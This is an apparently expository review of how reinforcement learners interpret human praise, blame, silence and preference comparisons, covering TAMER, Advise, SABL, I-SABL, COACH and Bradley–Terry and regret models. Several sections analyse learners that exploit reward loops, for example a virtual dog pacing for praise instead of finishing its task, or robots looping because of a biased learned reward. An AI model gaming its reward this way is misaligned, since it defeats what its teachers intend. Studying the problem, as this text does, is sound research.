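Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 people after exclusions. Success no longer depended much on γ, except that it was lower at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for an endless task. The rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. More praise was no longer associated with failure.

The far-sighted learners also seemed to have learned more from the teaching. Knox and Stone took the learners that had reached the water five times and placed them on ten squares away from the best route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. They then blocked the usual route just before its end. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A short-sighted learner knows which steps people praised, but a far-sighted one can also learn where the praised steps lead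 and work out a new route. Learners with a higher γ may also have visited more of the off-route squares during training, which could explain some of the difference.

A low γ makes misreading less likely but requires the teacher to direct every step. A high γ could reduce the teacher's work and might even let the learner find a better solution than the teacher had in mind, if the learner interprets the praise correctly.

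The maze was small enough for the learner to keep updating the value of every square, which isn't possible in larger tasks. When Knox and Stone switched to a method that mostly updates squares near the learner's current position, the learner took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 before. They suspect praise was again responsible. The learner starts by valuing every square at 0, and praise raises the value of the squares it has visited, so unexplored squares look worse and it stays near the familiar ones. Starting with high values for unexplored squares would encourage the learner to explore, but the learner would then spend a long time ignoring its teacher's feedback. Knox and Stone recommended a low γ for practical applications at the time, and a high γ with continuing tasks for research.

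Another version of the maze had a pit. When reaching the water or the pit ended the task, the less thorough planner was more likely to complete the training than the thorough one, probably because it was worse at finding loops. Improving a learner's ability to maximize reward can therefore make it worse at the task if the reward does not match what the teacher meant.

### How people use rewards

These studies show that people's praise often contains loops, but people might remove the loops once they understood that the learner was collecting reward. Ho and colleagues tested this in experiments with a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to go up two tiles and right two to reach a house, without entering the four garden tiles. Teachers responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

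In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 different dogs. The feedback from 36 of these people created at least one loop that a dog could exploit. The researchers asked participants which sequences of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing, so they didn't have to assume that one scolding cancels out one word of praise. One loop followed the path for three steps and then returned to the start through the garden. It earned an average total of +1.20, even though two of its six steps were wrong, one into the garden and one within it.

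People meant different things by their responses. Fifteen praised correct moves and blamed incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged the tile, so they praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight followed other patterns. Most of the people who judged tiles had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. A dog that treats their praise as reward can collect it by walking up and down the path, without being blamed. But a learner that takes each response as a judgment of the action would also misread them, inferring that walking away from the house was correct.

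Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half using only physical rewards and punishments, such as food and shocks, and half using only words. The results were about the same, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group producing a loop. The original results therefore don't seem to depend on the scale having mixed physical responses with words, which people naturally use to comment. People apparently used treats to comment too.

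People who judge isolated moves can't adjust to a dog's progress, so in two further experiments each person taught a single dog over several game days. The dog's improvement was programmed in advance, but participants believed they were causing it. The loop through the garden still earned a total of +0.67 on average after two perfect days, but this had fallen to +0.19 after seven, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

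This weakens the claim that people always leave loops in place. Ho and colleagues reply that people still praised the intermediate steps, at an average of about 0.43, and that other loops may have remained. They also argue that someone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative. In addition, the total fell only after a long run of success, and a dog that maximized reward would probably have started exploiting the loop before then. People may have praised less simply because the dog no longer needed to be told it was right.

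The final set of experiments replaced the programmed dog with real learners. In the first experiment, 180 people each taught one of six kinds of learner for ten game days. Four kinds maximized reward, two by trial and error and two by planning with a map of the grid. In each pair, one started with high expectations for untried actions. The other two kinds treated each response as evidence of whether the action was correct, and differed in their initial assumptions about what the teacher might want. All six took a random action 20% of the time.

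By the end, people had taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a signal consistently went into the house. The others tended to stay outside and collect praise for steps along the path. A simulated teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house, blamed wrong moves and gave no praise along the way could teach all six, so the task wasn't too hard for them.

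People showed no sign of discovering this strategy. They gave the reward maximizers no less praise for intermediate steps than they gave the other learners, and they gave slightly more to the learners that planned, which were the best at exploiting it. Trial-and-error learners did somewhat better than planners because they were more likely to settle on entering the house before they found a loop that earned more reward. Two further experiments with 180 people each, one without random actions and one with a virtual child in place of the dog, led to the same main conclusion.

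There is strong evidence that people don't naturally teach the way a far-sighted reward maximizer needs, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. A teacher who assumes the dog cares only about its next treat would also praise every correct step, because a dog that ignores later rewards (γ = 0) doesn't exploit loops. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that short-sighted learners avoid the problem, but their teaching experiments compared learners that read feedback as a signal mainly with learners that look ahead.

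### Testing different discount factors

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied γ directly. A virtual dog stands on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and the teacher has to get it to prefer walking right on every tile. The dog starts on the tile next to the door and returns there whenever it goes through. If it goes through each time, it never visits the other three tiles, so the teacher has to lure or drive it left and then teach it the opposite on the way back.

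The dogs were Q-learners, a common type of reinforcement learner that keeps a score for each action in each state. After an action a in state s, the dog updates its score with

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · best score in the next state)

Here r is the teacher's response, and the learning rate α sets how much the new information replaces the old score. Chuang and colleagues used α = 0.9 and γ = 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9.

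They first calculated how many steps an ideal teacher would need, a version of the teaching dimension. The average was 11 for every Q-learner they considered. A teacher who knows the update rule and the dog's current scores can choose a response that puts the action in any position among the alternatives. A higher γ changes the size of the response needed, but not the number of steps.

That proof allows responses of any size, but participants used a slider from −1 to 1. Suppose a dog has a score of 0 for moving left, and the best score on the tile to its left is 2. The teacher wants to discourage the move and gives the strongest possible blame, −1. With γ at 0, the new score is −0.9. With γ at 0.9, it is 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.72, so the blame has made the move more attractive. The teacher would need a response below −1.8 to push the score below 0, which the slider doesn't allow.

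In the experiment, 749 people trained up to three dogs each, for at most 40 steps per dog. The experiment included two simple signal readers as well as the Q-learners. One signal reader adds up all the responses it has received for an action on a given tile, and the other averages them.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
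| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Signal reader that adds | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Signal reader that averages | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People successfully trained about half of the dogs at γ = 0 and under a quarter at γ = 0.9. Even successful training took 21 to 25 steps on average, about twice as long as the ideal. The researchers left out 203 dogs that had learned in fewer than 11 steps, attributing these results mostly to luck or misunderstanding. Including them would have raised the success rates.

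The slider's limits probably explain some of the difficulty at γ = 0.9, but not all of the pattern. With γ at 0.45 and no response above 1, the next tile can add at most about 0.82 to an action's score, so full blame still outweighs it. Yet success had fallen to about 36%. At γ = 0, where small responses are enough, people still failed with half the dogs. Much of the difficulty must come from planning the detour.

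The signal readers' poor results seem to contradict Ho and colleagues, whose participants taught such learners easily. The results probably differ because Chuang's task requires the teacher to change direction. In Ho's task, a step that was right on the first day was still right on the last, so every honest response added to the evidence. In Chuang's task, a teacher who honestly praises every step toward the door keeps the dog beside it. To get the dog to the far tiles, the teacher has to blame it for going home or praise it for walking away, and a signal reader takes that feedback as evidence about the target.

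Such a learner is also slow to change its scores when the feedback changes. Suppose the teacher has praised a left turn three times with +1 and now gives −1. The score drops from about 1 to −0.8 in the Q-learner with γ at 0, from 3 to 2 in the learner that adds, and from 1 to 0.5 in the one that averages. The last two both need four responses of −1 before their scores fall below 0. Chuang and colleagues show that the averaging learner is itself a Q-learner with γ at 0, except that its learning rate shrinks with each response to the same action. The averaging learner's success rate was about half that of the fast learner, so setting γ to 0 isn't enough to make a learner easy to teach in this task.

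Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond strongly to the latest feedback. The comparison with the averaging learner supports the claim about the latest feedback, although all the standard Q-learners used the same learning rate of 0.9. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other tasks. A task that forces teachers to reverse themselves is bound to favor learners that forget quickly.

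The experiment also tested whether people teach better when they can see how the learner interprets their feedback. A "brain scanner" above the tiles showed every participant the dog's current scores and the direction it planned to move from each tile. For half the participants, the display also changed as they moved the slider, so they could preview the effect of a response before giving it. The preview made no detectable difference to the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps in successful training. At γ = 0.9, the preview could show that blame was about to raise the score of a wrong move, but a teacher whose slider was already at −1 could not give a stronger response.

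## Praise, blame and silence taken as comments on behaviour

The virtual dog paces outside the door because praise is its reward. It would have no reason to pace if it treated each response as evidence about the policy the teacher wants, written π*. Such a learner applies Bayes' rule to the whole history of the teaching:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ₜ P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

Here fₜ is the teacher's response to action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all steps. For each response, the learner multiplies a candidate policy's score by the probability that a teacher who wanted this policy would have responded that way.

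Suppose the dog considers only two policies, always walking toward the house and always walking away from it, and assumes that 90% of the teacher's responses are correct. In one lap of the loop, it is blamed for the step back and praised for the step forward. Each response has a probability of 0.9 if the teacher wants the dog in the house and 0.1 if not. The odds move from even to 81 to 1 (0.81 against 0.01) in favor of the house, and the dog goes in. Further laps would only strengthen that conclusion, because this learner doesn't add up praise.

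Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue in *Social is special* (2017) that people learn from one another's praise in much the same way. In one example, a toddler struggles to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then has to leave, but the toddler keeps trying until she succeeds. She would have had no reason to continue if she only wanted praise, but continuing makes sense if she took the encouragement to mean that she was on the right track.

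Advise, the algorithm that treats each response as "right" or "wrong" with a fixed reliability, is a simple learner of this kind. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it needs only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative responses to an action. At 90% reliability, a difference of two raises the probability that the action is right from 0.5 to 0.99. Advise then multiplies the policy learned from the task's other rewards by this probability. If the teacher doesn't respond to a step, Advise learns nothing about what the teacher wants.

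### What silence means

Many dog trainers give plenty of treats and little punishment, so for their dogs, getting no treat means they did the wrong thing. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did nothing wrong. A learner that counts praise as +1 and blame as −1 has no good number for silence. It can use 0, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that this doesn't settle whether to keep the action or try another, because 0 is better than blame but worse than praise.

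Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model when teachers stay silent. The teacher first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the teacher thinks the action was right, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise give praise; if they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise give blame.

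| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Blame | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose a teacher never misjudges an action and stays silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right to

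0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2

With a second teacher, who has the reverse habits, silence raises the chance to 0.8. After three silences for the same action, the chance is about 0.02 with the first teacher and 0.98 with the second. If a teacher is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, silence carries no information and the chance stays at 0.5. A teacher's misjudgments weaken the evidence, so if the first teacher misjudges 10% of actions, one silence lowers the chance only to 0.26.

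The teacher's habits affect only how the learner should interpret silence. In the rows for praise and blame, the factor containing μ is the same in both columns, so it cancels out. A learner that is wrong about the teacher's habits therefore still interprets praise and blame correctly.

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs someone to specify μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, while I-SABL infers them. Once praise and blame have made the right action clear in some situations, I-SABL can compare how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions there. If silence mostly followed wrong actions, I-SABL treats silence in other situations as evidence against the action taken.

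I-SABL does this by repeating two steps. It takes its best guess at the teacher's policy and calculates how well each combination of habits would explain the history if that guess were correct. It then makes a new guess, giving more weight to the habits that fit better, and stops when the guess no longer changes. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest score:

w₁ · (praises − blames) + w₂ · silences

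The weight w₂ is negative if silence tends to follow wrong actions and positive if it tends to follow right ones. For a teacher known to stay silent after 20% of the actions they judge right and 80% of those they judge wrong, with an error rate of 10% in those judgements, w₁ would be about 2.2 and w₂ about −1.05. Two silences would count against an action almost as much as one instance of blame.

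### Tests of SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run to that side. People could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when the training was finished.

In the first study, SABL learned the right move for all 12 points in 53% of sessions. Two learners that averaged the feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19% of sessions. The result supports treating feedback as evidence, but it doesn't show that interpreting silence helps, because the researchers had set SABL to ignore silence. Part of the gap may also exist because SABL used only the last response to each move, which let people correct a slip immediately, while the other two learners added up repeated key presses.

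The second study did test the use of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which ignored silence. The two took about equally long to get three quarters of the moves right. The advantage probably appeared late because I-SABL needs some praise and blame before it can interpret silence.

The participants were unusually well suited to I-SABL, since the second study recruited from dog-training forums. In about three quarters of its sessions, people began by praising most right moves and ignoring most wrong ones, compared with under half in the first study. Only 26 of the 43 people completed any training. In later studies with paid online workers, teachers usually responded to both right and wrong moves in 86% of sessions, and mostly just praised in only 11%. Teachers who respond to both are silent less often, and their silence is less informative.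 Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

Loftin and colleagues also measured how much assuming the wrong habits slows the learner. The learner had to identify which of 192 possible policies a simulated teacher was teaching on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL, correct habits | SABL, silence ignored | SABL, opposite habits |
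|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises right steps | 69 | 65 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Mostly blames wrong steps | 76 | 51 | 191 | Usually failed |

If the teacher's habits are the opposite of what the learner assumes, the learner counts silence after a wrong step as approval, so more teaching doesn't help. A learner that ignores silence avoids this mistake but learns more slowly. I-SABL avoids the mistake and most of the delay, and it did no worse than SABL when the teacher responded to nearly everything.

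Interpreting silence can also save the teacher a lot of effort. With the teacher who mostly blamed, I-SABL needed only about 15 responses over its 76 steps, because it counted the growing number of silences as approval. But the simulated teachers followed the model exactly, and the learner was given their error rate.

People can also change their habits partway through. In the first study, 85% of sessions had the same habit in both halves. But one participant rewarded every right move at first, then only some of them at random, and ignored wrong moves throughout. Silence was a sign of a mistake early on and meant much less later. A learner with fixed weights of 2.2 for praise and −1.05 for silence would miss this change. After five praises for an action, 11 silent repetitions would bring that action's score below zero, and the learner would switch to an action it had never tried.

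### Silence that isn't a verdict

Some silences don't refer to a particular action. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some said they would deliberately hold back, either to let the robot explore or because it seemed to have mastered the task. One expected the robot to know what to do by now, and another had run out of ideas. The two probabilities in SABL can't represent such reasons, which concern the stage of learning rather than the last action.

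Silence can also mean "good enough". *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) builds on earlier research that treats the moment a person steps in as the limit of what they will tolerate. On this interpretation, everything the robot did before then was acceptable, but not necessarily what the person would have chosen. SABL has only the categories "right" and "wrong", so it would have to put such behavior in one or the other.

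A more cautious approach is to learn only from clear responses. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from users' reactions to its work. The model's first version could treat "I guess that'll do" as full approval. The third version checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict before learning from it, and learns nothing from silence, "hmm" or grudging acceptance.

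This check isn't reliable either. The project used a language model to write 6,506 reactions and then label them under the new rules. The model labeled about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval, although it had written them to express something else.

### Feedback that depends on current behavior

Advise and SABL also assume that a teacher judges an action against a fixed target, regardless of the learner's earlier behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in the experiment with the virtual dog and the green tiles. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog took a clumsy detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest route around them. In the third round, every dog took the clumsy detour.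 The researchers then compared participants' responses to the first step of that detour, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Behavior in the first two rounds | Mean response to the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest clean route | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group's responses differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Not everyone judged the step by the dog's progress. Some people must have blamed the improved dog too, because the mean was 9.8 while the median was 24. Hilpert and colleagues also found both kinds of judgment in what people wrote about their robots. Some comments compared the robot with its own past, such as one about how much its aim had improved, while others compared it with what the task required.

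MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. V^π(s) is the average of these values over the actions available in s, weighted by how often the learner takes each one.

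Suppose walking through the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest clean route 10. For a dog that always walks through the green tiles, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of 6. For a dog that always takes the shortest route, V is 10 and the detour has an advantage of −4. Teachers should therefore praise the first dog for taking the detour and blame the second for it, as they did in the experiment.

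People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. If a dog always takes the detour, V is 6 and the advantage of the detour is 0, so the teacher should give neither praise nor blame, but participants in this group gave the strongest blame on average. The feedback is good evidence that people take the learner's behavior into account, but it doesn't show that they calculate an advantage. They may also have been judging the detour by the instructions, which asked for the fastest route, or losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

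### Why praise fades

The advantage function also predicts that teachers will praise an action less as the learner masters it. Suppose the dog now chooses only between the shortest route and the detour, and takes the shortest route with probability p. The advantage of the shortest route is

10 − [10p + 6(1 − p)] = 4(1 − p)

The advantage of the shortest route is 3.6 when p, the probability that the dog takes it, is 0.1. It falls to 2 when p is 0.5, 0.4 when p is 0.9, and 0 once the dog always takes that route. The advantage of the detour is −4p, so a detour deserves more blame as the dog gets better at taking the shortest route. In 7% of sessions in Loftin and colleagues' first study, teachers behaved like this, mostly praising at first and later blaming mistakes as well.

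Gradually reducing praise lets the teacher concentrate on what the learner still gets wrong, but it can harm a learner that relies on the same feedback throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted praise. They wanted a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first trained it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up to a large number. Then they trained it to move toward the cylinder.

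The robot correctly stayed still when shown both objects, but moved forward after a single reward. To see why, suppose TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A reward of 1 would lower its prediction for staying, and once that prediction fell below 3, the robot would move forward. The teacher meant "yes, like that", but the learner trained as if staying was worth less than it had predicted.

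### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to avoid this. It belongs to a family of methods in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the teacher's feedback replaces the critic. After each response, the learner changes the numbers θ that determine its policy by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

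Here f is the feedback and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the current probability of the action, compensates for the learner getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

In COACH, praise of any size makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. So one more reward after many can't reverse what the learner has learned, and the teacher can stop praising once the behaviour is right. Unlike I-SABL, COACH can't learn from silence, even if the teacher consistently uses silence to mark mistakes.

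A teacher who gives the exact advantage should praise and blame in equal measure, because the advantages of the learner's actions average out to zero, but people tend to praise more. In theory COACH still works, because adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change the average update. But in a short session, too much praise could strengthen whatever the learner happens to do first.

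The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. To allow for people's reaction time, the program applied each piece of feedback to what the robot had done six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the steps before that. It applied particularly strong rewards to much earlier steps as well.

A robot running COACH learned five behaviors, each in under two minutes. The first three were following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball,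 the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave one strong reward. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviors but not the other two. While learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. It also could not apply one reward to a long series of earlier actions, which the technique with the ball depends on.

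The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH would interpret each response, so the test shows what COACH can do with a teacher who fits it but not how well it works with other people. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) also notes that it was unclear how COACH compares with more advanced versions of TAMER. Shah and colleagues' modified version depends less on the teacher's style, because their convergence proof covers feedback that reflects the target policy, a reward or an advantage.

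### Praise for what comes next

Every method so far has applied feedback to something the learner has already done, but people don't always use feedback that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The teachers could send Sophie positive or negative messages with the mouse, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described the messages as feedback.

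For eight of the 18 people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had used last. Fifteen of the 18 praised an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf Sophie was facing. This is the clearest sign that people were giving advice. Leaving a bowl or tray there empty is never part of baking a cake, so the praise only makes sense as a suggestion to use that object next.

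Sophie was an ordinary reinforcement learner and applied every message to what had just happened. If she had just put down the spoon when the teacher praised the bowl, she learned that putting down the spoon was good. A Bayesian learner would make the same mistake if its model of the teacher included only comments on past actions. To interpret the praise correctly, it would need to consider how likely a teacher is to praise an object that the robot should use next.

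Many people stopped clicking on objects when clicking didn't seem to work. Overall, though, the number of feedback messages per action rose over the first three quarters of the training, and for many people it approached or passed one. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline. In interviews, people said they had realized that their feedback was helping. The rise doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage function, which predicts fading praise only for actions the learner has mastered, because Sophie explored fairly randomly for much of the time. But a learner can't assume that feedback will decline over a session.

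### When the teacher model is wrong

A learner that treats feedback as evidence has no incentive to collect praise, but it depends on its model of the teacher. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) criticizes the usual assumption that people make random mistakes but have no systematic bias. It argues that how people give feedback varies from person to person, with context and over time.

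Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the explicit responses in their first two studies were wrong, and 3.4% in one later study. At these rates, further responses soon outweigh random mistakes, but they don't correct a learner's wrong model of its teacher.

Some people who taught Ho and colleagues' virtual dog praised it for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. If a learner assumes that each response judges the step and is right 90% of the time, three such praises would raise its estimate of the probability that walking away is correct from 0.5 to 0.999.

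Considering more than one teacher model helps the learner. Suppose it also allows for a teacher who praises the dog 90% of the time for being on the path, whichever way it walks, and initially treats both kinds of teacher as equally likely. After three praises, the probability that it should walk away is only 0.67, and more praise of this kind won't raise it further. The learner still doesn't know where to go, but it is no longer almost certain of the wrong answer. This works only if the designer has thought of the right kind of teacher. I-SABL, for instance, can learn how often a teacher stays silent, but it can't discover that the teacher is judging tiles instead of steps.

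Another weakness of feedback that depends on the learner's behavior is that the teacher may be wrong about that behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers can't see the learner's policy and have to estimate it from what the learner does. In the example with two routes, a dog that takes the shorter route half the time deserves praise of 2. A teacher who thinks the dog already takes it 90% of the time would give only 0.4, and the dog would learn more slowly. A teacher who didn't notice how badly the dog had been doing might even blame the dog for an improvement.

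People can be badly wrong about what a robot has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot wasn't learning, but its scripted movements and gaze made it look as if it was. Teachers responded by exaggerating their demonstrations and adjusting their timing. A teacher might also stop praising an action that such a robot only appeared to have learned.

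Even with a correct teacher model, the learner only finds out what the teacher believes is right. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show that feedback can reflect a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and that standard methods can mistake these beliefs for preferences. Suppose an owner wrongly thinks the back door is locked and blames a robot for every step toward it. The robot may conclude that the owner doesn't want it to use that door, but the owner wants it to take the quickest way out, and the back door is the quickest.

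This kind of error is hard to detect from the feedback alone because it is consistent. A learner that also gets some reward from the task itself has a better chance of detecting it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted praise, and Advise and COACH as using feedback to guide the learner. Advise combines the feedback with a policy learned from the task's own reward, so if the robot often gets out through the back door, its experience can eventually outweigh the blame. The amount of experience needed depends on how reliable Advise assumes the teacher to be, and would be far greater at 99% than at 70%.

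*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes learners that used a neural-network version of TAMER and outperformed the people who had trained them. People can often recognize a good move that they couldn't have made, so a teacher's lack of skill is less of a problem than a mistaken idea of what counts as good.

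## Comparisons and ratings taken as preferences

People who can't perform a task or score an attempt at it can often tell which of two attempts is better. A designer can therefore show the teacher two short clips of the learner's behavior, ask which is better, and use many such choices to infer a reward function for the learner to maximize. Since the teacher never states a reward, the designer has to make an assumption about how people's choices depend on it.

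The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each clip a score, and the probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the two clips have equal scores, the teacher picks each one half the time. The teacher picks a clip 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if its score is higher by 2.

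Training fits the reward function to the comparisons by minimizing the usual loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the teacher's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward function scores the preferred clip 2 points higher than the other clip, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

The Bradley–Terry model treats every inconsistent choice as chance, but people also have different tastes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training chatbot characters for social conversation, including an experiment in which three people compared each pair of replies. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. When one randomly selected person's choice counted as the correct answer, accuracy stayed at 59% or 60%. A 70–30 split may mean that everyone is slightly unsure or that two groups firmly disagree, and the Bradley–Terry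 model gives both cases the same scores.

### What people compare

The designer also has to decide what the score of a clip stands for. Most systems use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. The alternative is regret, or how far the clip falls short of the best possible behavior:

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a given state. A clip's score is then the negative of its regret. For a single step, this score is the optimal advantage, which compares the action with the best one available rather than with the learner's current behavior.

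Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, and two three-step clips both start with it five steps from the goal. In one clip it walks toward the goal, and in the other it walks away.

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Best possible total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end | −2 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

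Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Most people would surely choose the clip that heads toward the goal. The regrets differ by 6, so the regret model, which applies the logistic function to that difference, gives this choice a probability of about 99.8%.

Luck also affects the two models differently. If a driver runs a red light and gets home early, the clip has a high partial return. Regret, in the version for uncertain outcomes, depends on the decision's expected results, so the lucky escape doesn't improve the score. The two models make the same predictions if chance plays no part and both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over.

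*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested both models on choices made by people. The regret model described the choices better, and learners that used it also performed better. But the regret model assumes that the teacher knows the best possible behavior. For example, an owner who wrongly believes the back door is locked will measure regret against the wrong route.

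### Assuming the wrong comparison

Systems that assume people compare by partial return often work well, which is surprising if people actually compare by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in that case, these systems learn an approximation of the optimal advantage function and treat it as reward.

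In the robot example, a learner that assumes partial return must attribute the strong preference for the first clip to the rewards within the two clips. It can do so by giving each step toward the goal a reward of c and each step away a reward of c − 2. Over three steps, the difference comes to 6, as required. The optimal advantages of these steps are 0 and −2, so the learner has found the optimal advantages plus an unknown constant, c. It then treats these sums as rewards to collect.

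This does no harm if c is 0. The right step then earns zero reward and every mistake earns a negative reward, so the policy with the most reward is the one that makes no mistakes, whatever the discount factor. Using the advantages as rewards can even speed up learning. The true reward is −1 for every step, right or wrong, so a learner has to discover which steps lead to the goal, whereas the advantages penalize each wrong step immediately. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a Q-learner learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

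However, the comparisons don't determine c. Both clips have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. Suppose training happens to end with c at 1.5. Steps toward the goal then earn 1.5 and steps away earn −0.5. A robot that values later rewards fully gains 1 each time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes. The virtual dog outside the house behaved the same way, although this teacher never gave any praise.

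A negative constant has the opposite effect. If even the right steps receive a penalty of 0.5, a robot that should patrol a building forever will try to end the patrol. Ending it may bring a large penalty, but that penalty is finite, while the penalties for patrolling add up without limit.

Knox and colleagues compared a learner that treats advantages as rewards with one that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, the total reward of the best available loop predicted which learner would do better, and in the other two both were close to optimal. Treating advantages as rewards hurt performance when a loop with positive total reward kept the learner in a task that should end, or when loops with negative total reward drove it out of a task that should continue. It helped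 when the bias happened to suit the task. Harm was therefore rare, but the worlds were small and the simulated teachers all based their comparisons on regret.

Picking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem because c is the same for every action. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, as TAMER does. A designer who doesn't want to commit to the regret model can instead use clips that continue past the end of the task, with the reward there fixed at 0. For example, one clip might show the robot reaching the goal in one step and staying there for two, and another might show three correct steps farther from the goal. Neither contains a mistake, so a teacher who compares by regret has no preference. The first clip scores c and the second 3c, which are equal only if c is 0. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, such clips moved the value of the best action closer to 0 but didn't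 bring it to 0, and they warn that some bias for or against ending a task often remains.

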